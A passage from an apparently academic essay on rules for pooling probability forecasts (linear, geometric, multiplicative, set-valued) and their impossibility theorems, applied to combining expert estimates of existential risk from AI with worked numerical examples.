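Philosophers call plain multiplication "upco", a name from a 2016 article by Easwaran and colleagues, *Updating on the Credences of Others*. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend it without mentioning a shared prior. In their example, a voter gives candidate X a 40% chance of winning, then reads a column by someone equally competent and well informed who says 80%. The voter settles on a new figure for X and adjusts other opinions to fit, using Jeffrey conditionalization. This leaves unchanged the chance of any other event given that X wins, and its chance given that X loses. A second column then gives candidate Y, who is running for a different seat, a 60% chance.

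A voter who reads two columns about an election should end up with the same opinions whichever she reads first. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, the voter starts with a 30% chance that both candidates win, 10% that only X does, 20% that only Y does and 40% that neither does. Multiplying the odds leads her to the same opinions in either order in this example, but averaging does not.

| | Column on X first | Column on Y first |
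|---|---|---|
| Averaging: chance that X wins | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| Averaging: chance that Y wins | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Multiplying odds: chance that X wins | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Multiplying odds: chance that Y wins | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The four possibilities start in the proportions 3:1:2:4. With upco, the column on X multiplies them by 8, 8, 2 and 2, and the column on Y multiplies them by 6, 4, 6 and 4. The order of multiplication makes no difference. The philosopher Hartry Field found essentially this result in 1978, for sensory experience instead of newspaper columns.

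Pettigrew and Weisberg also prove that no other rule that meets four conditions guarantees this agreement. Swapping the two forecasts must not change the pooled forecast. A small change in either forecast must not make the pooled forecast jump. If one forecast is 50%, raising the other must raise the pooled forecast. Two forecasts of 50% must pool to 50%.

The last condition is the doubtful one for AI risk. Pettigrew and Weisberg justify it by saying that two people with no opinion are no better informed than one, which treats 50% as having no opinion. That may be reasonable for a close election, but someone who gives a 50% chance of existential catastrophe has a strong opinion, and the condition builds in the prior of one half that produced 0.03% in the table above. The argument also concerns a person who consults sources one after another, whereas an organiser who collects all the forecasts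 on one question at once doesn't have to consider their order. Pettigrew and Weisberg claim only that upco is the one rule that works in every case where their assumptions are reasonable, not that it is always best.

### How much of the evidence each rule keeps

Under special conditions, geometric pooling can also capture all of the forecasters' private evidence. Baccelli and Stewart assume that the forecasters share a prior, that each learns for certain that some possibilities are false, and that each then reports a probability for every possibility. They prove that the geometric pool then equals the shared prior updated on everyone's combined evidence.

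In one example, four possibilities start out equally likely. One forecaster learns that the fourth is false, and the other learns that the second and third are false. Only the first possibility is left, and the geometric pool gives it 100%. The arithmetic mean gives it 42% and leaves 58% on possibilities that one of the forecasters knows to be false.

Pettigrew and Weisberg object in *Geometric Pooling* that pooling based on the harmonic mean, another kind of average, recovers the evidence equally well, so the result doesn't single out the geometric mean. They also point out that a forecaster who reports a probability for every possibility has already revealed the evidence, because the possibilities it ruled out have probability zero. The group could simply update on that evidence. A more basic difficulty for AI risk is that hardly any evidence rules out a possibility for certain.

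In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg use a test that is closer to ordinary evidence. Two people start with the same flat prior over the possible biases of a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Each then reports a probability for every possible bias. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, but the geometric pool is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100. It favors the same biases as the full data would, but with too little confidence. With fifty people, the pool would reflect only a fiftieth of the data. Upco, which multiplies the probabilities, keeps all of the data, and Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that this makes it specially suited to opinions about chances.

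Multiplying is risky when the same people pool more than once. Suppose the two toss once each, pool, adopt the result, then toss and pool again. They get one head and one tail in the first round and two tails in the second. Multiplying counts the first two tosses twice, so they end up believing what two heads in six tosses would justify. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion of heads at one in four. AI forecasters who see the panel's earlier results and revise towards them before the next survey are in a similar position, which is a good reason not to multiply their odds.

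### When one forecaster is close to zero

The main objection to both rules is that a single extreme forecast can dominate the pool. One forecast of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, whatever the other forecasts are, unless one of them is 100%. In that case, neither rule gives an answer. Forecasters seldom give AI risk a probability of exactly zero, but they do give very small probabilities. For example, on a panel of ten with equal weights, nine members might put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% while the tenth gives a lower figure.

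| Tenth member's forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.001% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.00001% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 0 |

One member in ten at 0.001% more than halves the geometric pool, and each further zero after the decimal point in that member's forecast cuts the pooled odds by about a fifth. The effect is the same at the other end of the scale, where a tenth member at 99.999% would raise the geometric pool to 30% but the mean to only 19%.

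Multiplicative pooling is far more sensitive. If the panel's shared prior was 10%, the nine members who still say 10% have no private evidence, and the pool is exactly the tenth member's 0.001%. This would be correct if the tenth member had found evidence about 11,000 times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one. Baccelli and Stewart similarly defend letting one member's zero set the pool to zero, because in their setting a zero always rests on knowledge, which the group ought to adopt. But it is hard to imagine evidence about AI risk as strong as the tenth member would need, and the sceptic in the adversarial collaboration who was unsure how many zeros to write was not reporting any.

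One remedy is to give the outlier less weight. Halving the tenth member's weight relative to the others raises the geometric pool from 4.2% to 6.4%. This may be justified if the weight comes from a record of past accuracy, but choosing the weight after seeing the forecast is only an indirect way of choosing the answer.

Dropping the outlier goes further and returns the pool to 10%. This makes sense if the outlier is a typing error, but it also discards a real dissenter, who may be the only member to have noticed something important. In the adversarial collaboration, the two people with the lowest forecasts were the most extreme members of a camp that made up half the group.

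Organisers can also bound the forecasts, for example by treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1%. The tenth member then still counts as a strong sceptic, and the pool is 6.5%. Cromwell's rule is a weaker requirement, that nobody assign zero to a possibility. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. But bounding would turn a unanimous forecast of 0.001% into 0.1%. It also violates external Bayesianity, because new evidence that moved a forecaster from 0.001% to 0.01% would leave that forecaster's contribution unchanged.

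Even so, bounding is the best of the three remedies when pooling forecasts of AI risk. It removes differences between tiny numbers that forecasters can't reliably tell apart, while keeping the sceptics in the pool. Organisers should set the bound before they see any forecasts, because it can change the result. A floor of 1% would have given 8.0%. Replacing only the two forecasts of 0.0001% in the collaboration with 0.1% would raise the geometric pool of all 22 from 1.2% to about 2.2%. A floor of 0.1% would leave the pool of the two camps' medians at 1.7%, because the sceptics' median of 0.12% is already above it.

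## Properties that no pooling rule can combine

Linear pooling lets organisers combine the forecasts for each event separately. Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether people pool before or after they update on new evidence. Both properties would be useful to a panel on AI risk, which asks many questions and keeps getting news, but the only rule that has both copies one member's forecasts and ignores the rest.

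A two-step forecast shows why the properties conflict. Let A be the event that developers build transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Let B be the event that a catastrophe follows. The first forecaster gives A a probability of 0.8, and gives B a probability of 0.5 if A happens. The second gives 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives each forecaster's probabilities for the three possible outcomes.

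| | AI and catastrophe | AI without catastrophe | No such AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second forecaster | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Geometric pool | 0.118 | 0.354 | 0.528 |

If transformative AI arrives, someone who pooled linearly in advance updates the pool and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.21/0.50 = 0.42. Someone who waits for the forecasters to update first averages 0.5 and 0.1 and gets 0.30. The geometric pool gives 0.25 in either order, because each forecaster's probability of A is a factor in the probabilities of both of the first two outcomes, so it doesn't change their ratio. But before the update, the geometric pool gives A a probability of 0.472, whereas geometrically pooling the two forecasts for A alone would give 0.5.

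### Why only a dictatorship meets both requirements

Genest showed in 1984 that a pooling rule that satisfies two appealing axioms, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity, produces a consensus that "ignores all but one of the opinions expressed". The result holds when there are three or more possible outcomes, the rule must work for every set of forecasts, and evidence may rule some outcomes out.

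1. Suppose every forecaster gives some outcome a probability of zero. News that this outcome won't happen changes none of their forecasts, so by external Bayesianity it can't change the pool. But the news does set the outcome's pooled probability to zero, so it must have been zero already.
2. Eventwise independence and this treatment of zeros are all that the earlier proof about averaging needs. The rule must therefore be a weighted average with fixed weights.
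3. Updating a weighted average gives a different result from averaging updated forecasts. Take two forecasters with weights w and 1 − w. They give the news E probabilities p and q, and after learning E they give some event X probabilities x and y. Pooling first then gives a higher answer than updating first by

w(1 − w)(p − q)(x − y) / (wp + (1 − w)q).

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.12, the difference between 0.42 and 0.30. The difference disappears only if one forecaster has all the weight, if the two agree on how likely E was, or if they agree on X once they know E. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this last step to Madansky (1964). A rule that has to work for all forecasts must also work when the forecasters disagree on both, so it must give one forecaster all the weight. The same holds for a larger panel, because one member might disagree with the others while they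 agree among themselves.

If a panel answers a single yes/no question, averaging the log odds meets both requirements because there are only two outcomes. The requirements conflict once the organisers add a third outcome, for example by separating advanced AI with a catastrophe from advanced AI without one.

### Which requirement to give up

Giving up eventwise independence allows geometric pooling, but a group that acts on a geometric pool may reject an offer that every member wants to accept. For example, a contract might pay 11 at once, cost 60 if transformative AI arrives, and pay 100 if a survivable catastrophe follows. The first forecaster expects to gain 11 − 48 + 40 = 3, and the second expects to gain 11 − 12 + 2 = 1. The geometric pool implies an expected loss of about 5.5, so the group would turn the contract down. The linear pool implies a gain of 2. Elkin and Pettigrew derive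 from a theorem of Mongin (1995) that, among rules that return a single set of probabilities, only linear pools never reverse a unanimous preference in this way.

Even linear pools have this guarantee only if the members value outcomes the same way. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see a film that is either a nature documentary or a heist story. Jasper thinks a documentary is 75% likely, and values a documentary at 3 and a heist at −5. Kamal thinks a heist is 75% likely, and values a heist at 3 and a documentary at −5. Each expects a value of 1 from going and 0 from staying home, so both prefer to go. Averaging their probabilities makes each genre 50% likely, which lowers the expected value of going to −1 under either man's values. Mongin showed that no rule for producing one set of group probabilities avoids such cases when values differ.

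Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, proved a related result without assuming eventwise independence. The result applies to a decision-maker who consults experts and meets two conditions. If every expert expects at least as much from one option as from another, the decision-maker ranks it at least as high. If every expert becomes more optimistic about an option, the decision-maker doesn't become less optimistic about it. With four or more possible states of the world, the order of pooling and updating can affect the result unless the decision-maker always adopts the same expert's opinion.

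Yang responds by relaxing external Bayesianity, and the argument for doing so is good. For example, Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. An outbreak then occurs, so Alice is now certain it is mild, while Bob is still certain it is severe. Averaging their updated opinions gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2, but averaging their original opinions and then updating gives 1/11. The second answer reflects Alice's original view that an outbreak was unlikely, which her updated opinion no longer includes.

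Something similar happens with transformative AI. When it arrives, the linear pool's effective weight on the first forecaster rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because that forecaster gave it four times the probability the second did. This produces the higher figure of 0.42, which is better if forecasters who are right about the arrival of AI also tend to be right about its dangers. But a forecaster who correctly extended a trend in computing power may have no special knowledge of catastrophes, in which case 0.30 is more reasonable.

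Updated opinions also don't show how people respond to evidence. A forecaster who is at 90% after an encouraging test result may have been at 90% whatever the result. Yang sees this as another reason the two orders may differ, but notes that some authors consider the difference irrational, because someone who ignores it can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. If the two orders have to give the same result only when the experts agreed on the probability of the news, Yang's two conditions lead to linear pooling instead of dictatorship. For example, if both forecasters had put A at 0.5, the linear pool would have given 0.30 in either order.

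The case against eventwise independence is equally good. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two political scientists, and his question also covers whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes that possibility seriously, the man should give their opinion on residence no weight either. A rule that uses only the answers about residence has to ignore this warning sign. AI surveys contain milder ones, such as a forecaster giving a milestone a higher probability of being reached by 2030 than by 2040.

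Eventwise independence is probably the more useful of the two requirements for a published summary, because it lets readers check each pooled number against the forecasts for that question. Neither requirement matters enough for accuracy to justify ignoring all but one forecaster.

### Forecasters who agree that two events are unrelated

Another reasonable requirement is that the pool should keep any judgment of independence that all the forecasters share. Suppose two forecasters consider a security breach at an AI company and a court ruling on copyright to be independent. The first gives each event a probability of 0.8, and therefore gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to both happening. The second gives each event 0.2, and therefore gives 0.04 to both happening.

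The linear pool gives each event a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.34. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The pool therefore implies that news of the breach should raise the probability of the court ruling from 0.5 to 0.68, which neither forecaster believes.

The excess of 0.09 equals w(1 − w) times the forecasters' difference on the first event times their difference on the second, here 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6. It is zero only if one forecaster has all the weight or the two agree about at least one event. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to Laddaga (1977) and to Lehrer and Wagner (1983). Dietrich and List credit Wagner (1984) with extending it to all eventwise independent rules, apart from degenerate ones such as dictatorships.

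Geometric pooling always preserves independence when the only outcomes are the four combinations of the two events, because a geometric mean of products is the product of the geometric means. Here it gives each combination 0.25. It can fail when the outcomes are divided more finely. Suppose the organisers split "both happen" according to which event comes first, and the first forecaster is 90% sure that the breach would come first, while the second is 90% sure that the ruling would. Each event's pooled probability falls to 0.444, and the probability of both falls to 0.167, although independence would require 0.198. According to Dietrich and List, a 1987 result by Genest and Wagner shows that a wide class of rules can fail to preserve independence, including all non-dictatorial linear, geometric and multiplicative rules.

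How serious this is depends on why the events are independent. If one of the two forecasters is right and nobody knows which, a sensible observer should believe 0.34, because a breach would be evidence for the forecaster who expected one, and that forecaster also expects the ruling. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should preserve accidental independence, but find it more plausible that it should preserve independence that reflects how events cause one another.

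Lehrer and Wagner thought linear pooling's failure to preserve independence was harmless, but Elkin and Pettigrew disagree and construct a sure loss. Bill and Sue average their probabilities for a coin toss and for rain, and continue to treat the two as independent. A bookmaker buys four bets from them, one on each combination of outcomes, each paying $1,000 if that combination occurs. The price of each bet is $1,000 times the pooled probability of the combination or the product of the two separate pooled probabilities, whichever is lower. The four bets cost the bookmaker $947.50 and one of them must pay $1,000, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens. This is less damaging to linear pooling than it looks, because the linear pool is a coherent set of probabilities. Bill and Sue lose money only because they use it for some bets and assume independence for others, and a group that accepted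 the new correlation would avoid the loss.

### Risk estimates built from several steps

Many estimates of AI risk multiply a chain of conditional probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has six steps, from whether building the relevant systems will be feasible by 2070 to whether humanity's loss of power to them would be an existential catastrophe. His figures multiply to about 5%. When several people estimate the steps, the organisers can pool the estimates for each step and multiply the results, or multiply each person's probabilities and pool the products.

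The next table compares these methods for the two-step example and for a six-step chain where one forecaster gives every step a probability of 0.9 and another gives every step 0.5.

| Method | Risk, two steps | Risk, six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the final products | 21.0% | 27.4% |
| Arithmetic mean of each step, then multiply | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Geometric pool of each step, then multiply | 12.5% | 17.8% |
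| Geometric pool of the full list of outcomes | 11.8% | 12.9% |
| Geometric pool of the final products | 10.4% | 11.8% |

With six steps, the order of averaging and multiplying changes the answer by a factor of more than two. The full list for the fourth method contains the catastrophe and every point where the chain could stop.

With two steps, the mean of the products exceeds the product of the means by the covariance between the forecasters' answers to the two questions, which is 0.06 here. The covariance is positive because the forecaster who thinks transformative AI is more likely also thinks it is more dangerous. If the first forecaster had said 0.8 and 0.1 and the second 0.2 and 0.5, the mean of the products would have been 9%, but averaging each step and then multiplying would still have given 15%.

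Averaging each step separately gives equal weight to all four combinations of one person's view on arrival with one person's view on danger. The products of these combinations are 40%, 8%, 10% and 2%, and their mean is 15%. This method makes sense if the steps call for separate kinds of knowledge, so that an error on one step is little evidence of an error on another. Averaging the products keeps each person's answers together, which makes more sense if those answers all stem from one general view of AI. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for most disputes about AI risk. Simulations that draw each step's probability at random from the panel's answers also separate each person's answers, unless they draw all of one forecaster's answers together.

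Averaging each step also makes the answer depend on how many steps the argument is divided into. If two forecasters give a single step 0.64 and 0.04, the mean is 0.34. If the organisers split that step in two, and one forecaster gives each part 0.8 while the other gives each part 0.2, the pooled probability of passing both falls to 0.25, although neither forecaster has changed their mind. When the same people are more worried at every step, the pooled risk can become very small just because the argument has many steps.

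A report that shows pooled figures for each step can therefore look inconsistent. In the two-step example, the mean probabilities are 50% for A, 30% for B given A, and 21% for both, but 50% of 30% is 15%. The organisers can avoid this by publishing 42% (21% divided by 50%) as the pooled conditional probability, with a note that it isn't the mean of the answers to that question.

### Pooling the premises first

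Pooling the steps also has a principled defence. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2013) divides events into basic ones, which serve as premises, and events composed from them. The group pools the probabilities of the premises, then works out the rest using an estimate of how the premises depend on each other. Eventwise independence applies only to the premises, which answers the earlier objection about combinations such as "snow or wind".

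Averaging the premises appeals mainly because the group then reasons from premises to conclusions as a careful individual would. Agreement on a conclusion can be spurious, a worry Dietrich and List take from Mongin. Suppose one forecaster gives A a probability of 0.8 and B given A 0.1, while another gives 0.2 and 0.4. Both put the risk of A and B together at 8%, but for opposite reasons. Averaging the premises gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%, which is higher than either forecaster's answer. A group may prefer 12.5% if it wants a position it can explain, but it can hardly publish that number as its members' view when none of them would accept it.

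To apply the method here, the group can treat "transformative AI would cause a catastrophe" as a separate premise about a causal mechanism. Dietrich and List do the same in a climate example, where one premise is that carbon dioxide above some threshold causes ice-free Arctic summers. If the group takes the AI premise to be independent of whether transformative AI arrives, the premise-based answer in the running example is 0.5 × 0.30 = 15%. This method preserves the independence of the premises by construction, whereas linear pooling of all the outcomes would not.

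Dietrich and List also prove which formulas the method allows if the pool must be certain of anything that all the forecasters are certain of, including combinations of premises. With two logically unrelated premises, the group must use the same formula for both, but the formula needn't be an average and could, for example, be the median. With three or more such premises, the formula must be a weighted average with the same weights for every premise. So a group still can't vary the weights by subject unless it weakens the requirement about certainty.

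The theorem is less restrictive if each premise implies the one before, as "AI and catastrophe" implies "AI". The group could then take the plain geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling. For A this is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and for the catastrophe it is √(0.4 × 0.02) = 0.089. The geometric mean of the two conditional forecasts is 0.224, and 0.4 × 0.224 is also 0.089, so pooling the steps gives the same result as pooling the products. But without rescaling, the answer again depends on whether the group pools the chances that an event happens or the chances that it doesn't. Pooling the chances of avoiding a catastrophe would imply a risk of 23.3%, rather than 8.9%.

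Deciding what counts as a premise is harder. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test exists and that the choice may depend on context or language. Carlsmith's six steps are natural premises for someone who reasons about incentives and deployment. Another forecaster might start from how often new technologies have caused disasters and estimate the final probability directly. That forecaster treats the conclusion as the basic event and makes up probabilities for the six steps afterwards to fit it.

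### Fixing the list of outcomes in advance

A panel can keep external Bayesianity by pooling geometrically over a fixed list of outcomes. With the three outcomes above, it would report 47.2% for transformative AI and 11.8% for AI followed by catastrophe. These figures would be consistent with each other and update consistently.

The pooled probability of A still depends on how the outcomes are listed. It is 47.2%, below 50%, because the forecasters disagree about what happens after A. The geometric means of A's two parts add up to 0.358 before rescaling, compared with 0.4 for A as a single outcome. If the organisers had left A whole and split "no such AI" into two cases on which the forecasters disagreed just as much, the pooled probability of A would have been 52.8%. Asking for more detail about catastrophe therefore makes AI look less likely, and asking about delays has the opposite effect.

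Settling the list before any forecasts arrive prevents deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't make any one list right. The best an organiser can do is use the coarsest list that answers the panel's questions, and also publish the result for an alternative list if the two results differ greatly.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

All of these conflicts assume that the pool must return one probability for each event. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, treats external Bayesianity as a central constraint on pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew report that Stewart and Ojea Quintana showed that a pool can satisfy both external Bayesianity and eventwise independence if it returns a set of probabilities. The set contains every weighted average of the members' opinions. In the running example, the probability of A then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the probability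 of AI followed by catastrophe ranges from 0.02 to 0.40.

The order of pooling and updating no longer matters because updating only changes the weights in each mix. The equal mix becomes the mix with a weight of 0.8 on the first forecaster, another mix becomes the equal one, and the set still contains every mix. In either order, the chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives is between 0.1 and 0.5. No forecaster is a dictator, and the limits for each event depend only on the forecasts for that event.

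This set still fails to preserve independence, because it contains the equal mix that made the breach and the court ruling correlated. Elkin and Pettigrew therefore also consider keeping only the members' own opinions, with no mixtures. If every member considers two events independent, they are independent under every opinion in this set. This version satisfies all the requirements on their list, including those discussed here. But it does so by leaving the members' disagreement as it was, so it arguably doesn't pool their opinions at all.

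The drawback appears when someone has to make a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and a safeguard that prevents it costs 14. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is 21%, the linear pool of the final products, but not if it is any of the geometric figures for the two-step example. If the risk is a range from 2% to 40%, the answer depends on a separate decision rule, and Elkin and Pettigrew describe two.

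The first, called maximality, rejects an option only if some other option is better according to every probability in the set. Here it rejects neither buying nor not buying, so it gives the official no advice. If the safeguard cost 1, both forecasters would favour it and the rule would recommend buying. A set is useful in such cases because it shows that the decision doesn't depend on how anyone weighs the forecasters.

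The second rule, Γ-maximin, compares the options by their worst expected results. Going without the safeguard has a worst-case expected cost of 40, so the official buys it, and would do so at any price up to 40. The decision depends only on the highest forecast, so adding fifty forecasters at 2% would not change it. The method was supposed to avoid dictatorship, but it gives the most worried forecaster control over this decision, although someone else might control a different one.

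Groups that trade bets face a similar tradeoff. If a group buys only at or below its members' lowest probability and sells only at or above their highest, no member will ever think the price is bad. But the group would then refuse to trade a bet on AI being followed by catastrophe at any price between 2 and 40 cents on the dollar.

The method is also very sensitive to extreme opinions, because it has no weights to discount them. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that one expert with an unsupported view can stretch the group's range to something like 1% to 99%. The 22 final forecasts in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk would give a range from 0.0001% to 55%. There is also no good way to score such ranges, which is a serious drawback for a field that needs to build up a record. The main virtue of the Brier score is that forecasters always expect their own honest probabilities to do best,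 and several impossibility results show that no measure of accuracy for sets has this property. Elkin and Pettigrew mention one proposal for getting round this, but its technical details are unfinished.

A compromise is to allow only a limited range of weights. Yang analyses a decision-maker who does this and judges each option by its worst value within the range. If each of the two forecasters must have between 25% and 75% of the weight, the risk of AI followed by catastrophe lies between 11.5% and 30.5%, which is narrow enough to settle more decisions. However, this rule is not externally Bayesian. When transformative AI arrives, updating raises a 75% weight on the first forecaster to 92%, which is outside the permitted range, so the result again depends on whether pooling or updating comes first.

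## Choosing a rule by how forecasts are scored and where they differ

No pooling rule meets all the classical requirements, so a panel needs other grounds for choosing one. It can start from how the pooled forecast will be scored, or from why its members disagree.

### A matching pool for each score

The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) match each proper scoring rule with a pooling rule and call the method quasi-arithmetic pooling. For a yes/no question, the method uses the difference between a forecast's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. The pooled forecast is the one whose difference equals the weighted average of the forecasters' differences.

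With its sign reversed so that higher is better, the Brier score gives a forecast of p a score of −(1−p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. The difference is

−(1−p)² + p² = 2p − 1.

Averaging 2p − 1 over the forecasters amounts to averaging p, so the matching pool is linear. For the log score the difference is

ln p − ln(1−p) = ln(p/(1−p)),

which is the log odds, so the matching pool is geometric.

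Suppose an organiser would otherwise pick one forecaster at random, with chances equal to the weights, and report that person's forecast. The matching pool is guaranteed to beat the average score of this strategy, by the same amount whether or not the event happens. Any other forecast would gain less in one of the two cases, because a forecast above the pool scores worse if the event doesn't happen, and one below it scores worse if the event does.

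The next table shows the gains over a randomly picked camp for the two medians on existential catastrophe, 20% and 0.12%.

| Pooled forecast | Brier, catastrophe | Brier, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe | Log score, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% (arithmetic mean) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.87 | 0.006 |
| 1.7% (geometric pool) | −0.147 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

So 10.1% is the safe choice for someone who will face the Brier score, and 1.7% is the safe choice under the log score.

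However, the guarantee only compares the pool with a forecast picked at random. If both camps are far too high or far too low, the pool will be too. The guarantee also takes the weights as given and doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. Under the log score, anyone who puts the risk above about 4.8% should expect a forecast of 10.1% to score better than one of 1.7%, even though 10.1% has the smaller guaranteed gain. Both matching pools also stay between the lowest and highest forecasts, so neither can combine two independent forecasts of 80% into 94%.

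The argument also makes the choice of pooling rule depend on the choice of score, which Neyman and Roughgarden call a value judgement. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% can get very different log scores but nearly the same Brier score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses a 1989 theorem of Schervish to express this difference in terms of decisions. Suppose officials buy a safeguard whenever the risk exceeds a threshold c, which is the safeguard's cost as a share of the loss it prevents. The Brier score gives equal weight to mistakes at every threshold, while the log score gives them a weight of 1/(c(1−c)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. Most safeguards against an AI catastrophe would cost a small fraction of the loss, so the log score seems the better measure for this question. But it leads to geometric pooling only for someone who also wants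 the guarantee against a random pick.

### When each rule is exactly right

Tammet and colleagues mainly ask how two forecasts would have to arise for a given pooling rule to return the correct probability. For forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, the combined probabilities they derive range from 0.55 to 0.86.

| What the two numbers are | Correct rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in two equally likely cases, only one of which holds | Arithmetic mean | 0.55 |
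| Forecasts from independent evidence and a shared prior of one half | Multiplying the odds | 0.63 |
| The same, but both forecasters report twice the log odds their evidence justifies | Geometric pool | 0.57 |
| Chances of two events, the rarer of which happens only if the other does | Maximum | 0.80 |
| Chances of two independent events | p + q − pq | 0.86 |

The last two rows concern whether at least one of the events happens. The probability of this rises to 1 if the events overlap as little as possible.

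Tammet and colleagues illustrate the first row with a question about "Cambridge". The answer is yes with probability 0.3 if the questioner means the English city and 0.8 if they mean the one in Massachusetts. Someone who thinks the two meanings are equally likely should say 0.55.

Geometric pooling is justified in fewer cases than it may appear from the table. For it to be exact, two forecasters with independent evidence would have to report exactly double the log odds their evidence supports, for example by giving odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Ten forecasters would have to overstate their log odds tenfold. Geometric pooling is also exact when both forecasts repeat the same evidence, but two calibrated forecasters with the same evidence would give the same number, so the arithmetic mean would be exact too. Shared evidence alone is therefore no reason to prefer either average.

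### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues checked these results by simulation, running 100,000 to 400,000 rounds for each set-up. In the independent-evidence case, the event has a 50% chance in each round. Each forecaster sees a signal that is right between 55% and 95% of the time, knows how reliable it is, and reports the correct probability given that signal.

They then ran each situation for 100,000 rounds and measured, in bits, how far each rule's log score fell short of that of an "oracle" that knows the true probability in each round but not the outcome. For every bit lost, someone who bets on the pooled forecasts at even odds ends up with half as much money as the oracle.

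| Situation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings of a question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

*Loss in bits per round.*

Losing 0.089 bits per round would leave the bettor who averaged with about 1/478 of the oracle's money after 100 rounds. When only one reading applies, multiplying the odds does worse than always saying 50%, which would lose only 0.060 bits. Even with independent evidence, plain multiplication lost 0.056 bits per round when the shared prior was 0.3 instead of 0.5, because it counted the prior twice.

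The two kinds of average score almost the same in the first row, but not for forecasts near zero. If the two camps' views on AI catastrophe were equally likely alternatives, 10.1% would be correct, and reporting 1.7% instead would lose 0.14 bits on that question.

Counting correct yes/no predictions would miss all of this. For two forecasts p and q, the arithmetic mean is above 50% exactly when p + q > 1. The other two rules give more than 50% exactly when pq > (1−p)(1−q), which simplifies to the same condition. All three rules therefore make the same predictions and get the same share of them right. (With three forecasts they can differ. The mean of 99%, 40% and 5% is 48%, but the geometric pool is 60%.)

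The differences reappear when a decision depends on some other threshold. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that sends doubtful answers for human review. All three rules did equally well when a review cost half as much as the error it might prevent. When a review cost a fifth as much as the error and the evidence was independent, both kinds of average cost more than necessary, for example 0.182 per round against the oracle's 0.165. On existential catastrophe, all three rules predict "no", but an official deciding whether to buy a safeguard that costs 5% of the loss needs the probability itself, because the safeguard is worth buying at 10.1% but not at 1.7%.

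The study also covers a situation closer to a real panel, where the forecasters share some evidence and each have some of their own. No fixed multiple of the log odds was right in every round, because the correct adjustment depends on what the forecasters observed in that round. The best multiple was 0.6 for each forecaster's log odds, between the 0.5 of geometric pooling and the 1 of multiplication, and it still lost 0.044 bits.

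### When nobody knows how much evidence overlaps

Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of the problem. Two people forecast tomorrow's toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Each sees one toss land heads and reports a 2/3 chance of heads. The pooled forecast should be 2/3 if they watched the same toss and 3/4 if they watched different tosses. (Multiplying their odds would give 4/5, which is too high because the two tosses are independent only for someone who knows the coin's bias.) An organiser who sees only the two reports can't tell which case applies.

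Robust aggregation means looking for a rule that does tolerably well in every situation the organiser can't rule out. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) compares a pooled forecast with that of an omniscient expert who has all the forecasters' evidence and knows how it arose. A rule's regret is how much its average squared error exceeds the expert's in the situation where that gap is largest.

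With no restriction on the situation, no rule can guarantee a lower regret than always saying 50%. Suppose two forecasters each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the event happens if the results differ. Each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Every rule then has a regret of at least 1/4, and always saying 50% has a regret of exactly 1/4.

Arieli and colleagues therefore consider narrower cases. If one forecaster knows everything the other knows and possibly more, but nobody knows which one it is, the arithmetic mean has a regret of 0.0625. This worst case occurs when one forecaster knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer. The best rule reduces the regret to 0.0225 by giving more weight to forecasts near 0 or 1. When the forecasts are at most 0.4 apart, this rule weights each forecast p by 1/(p(1−p)).

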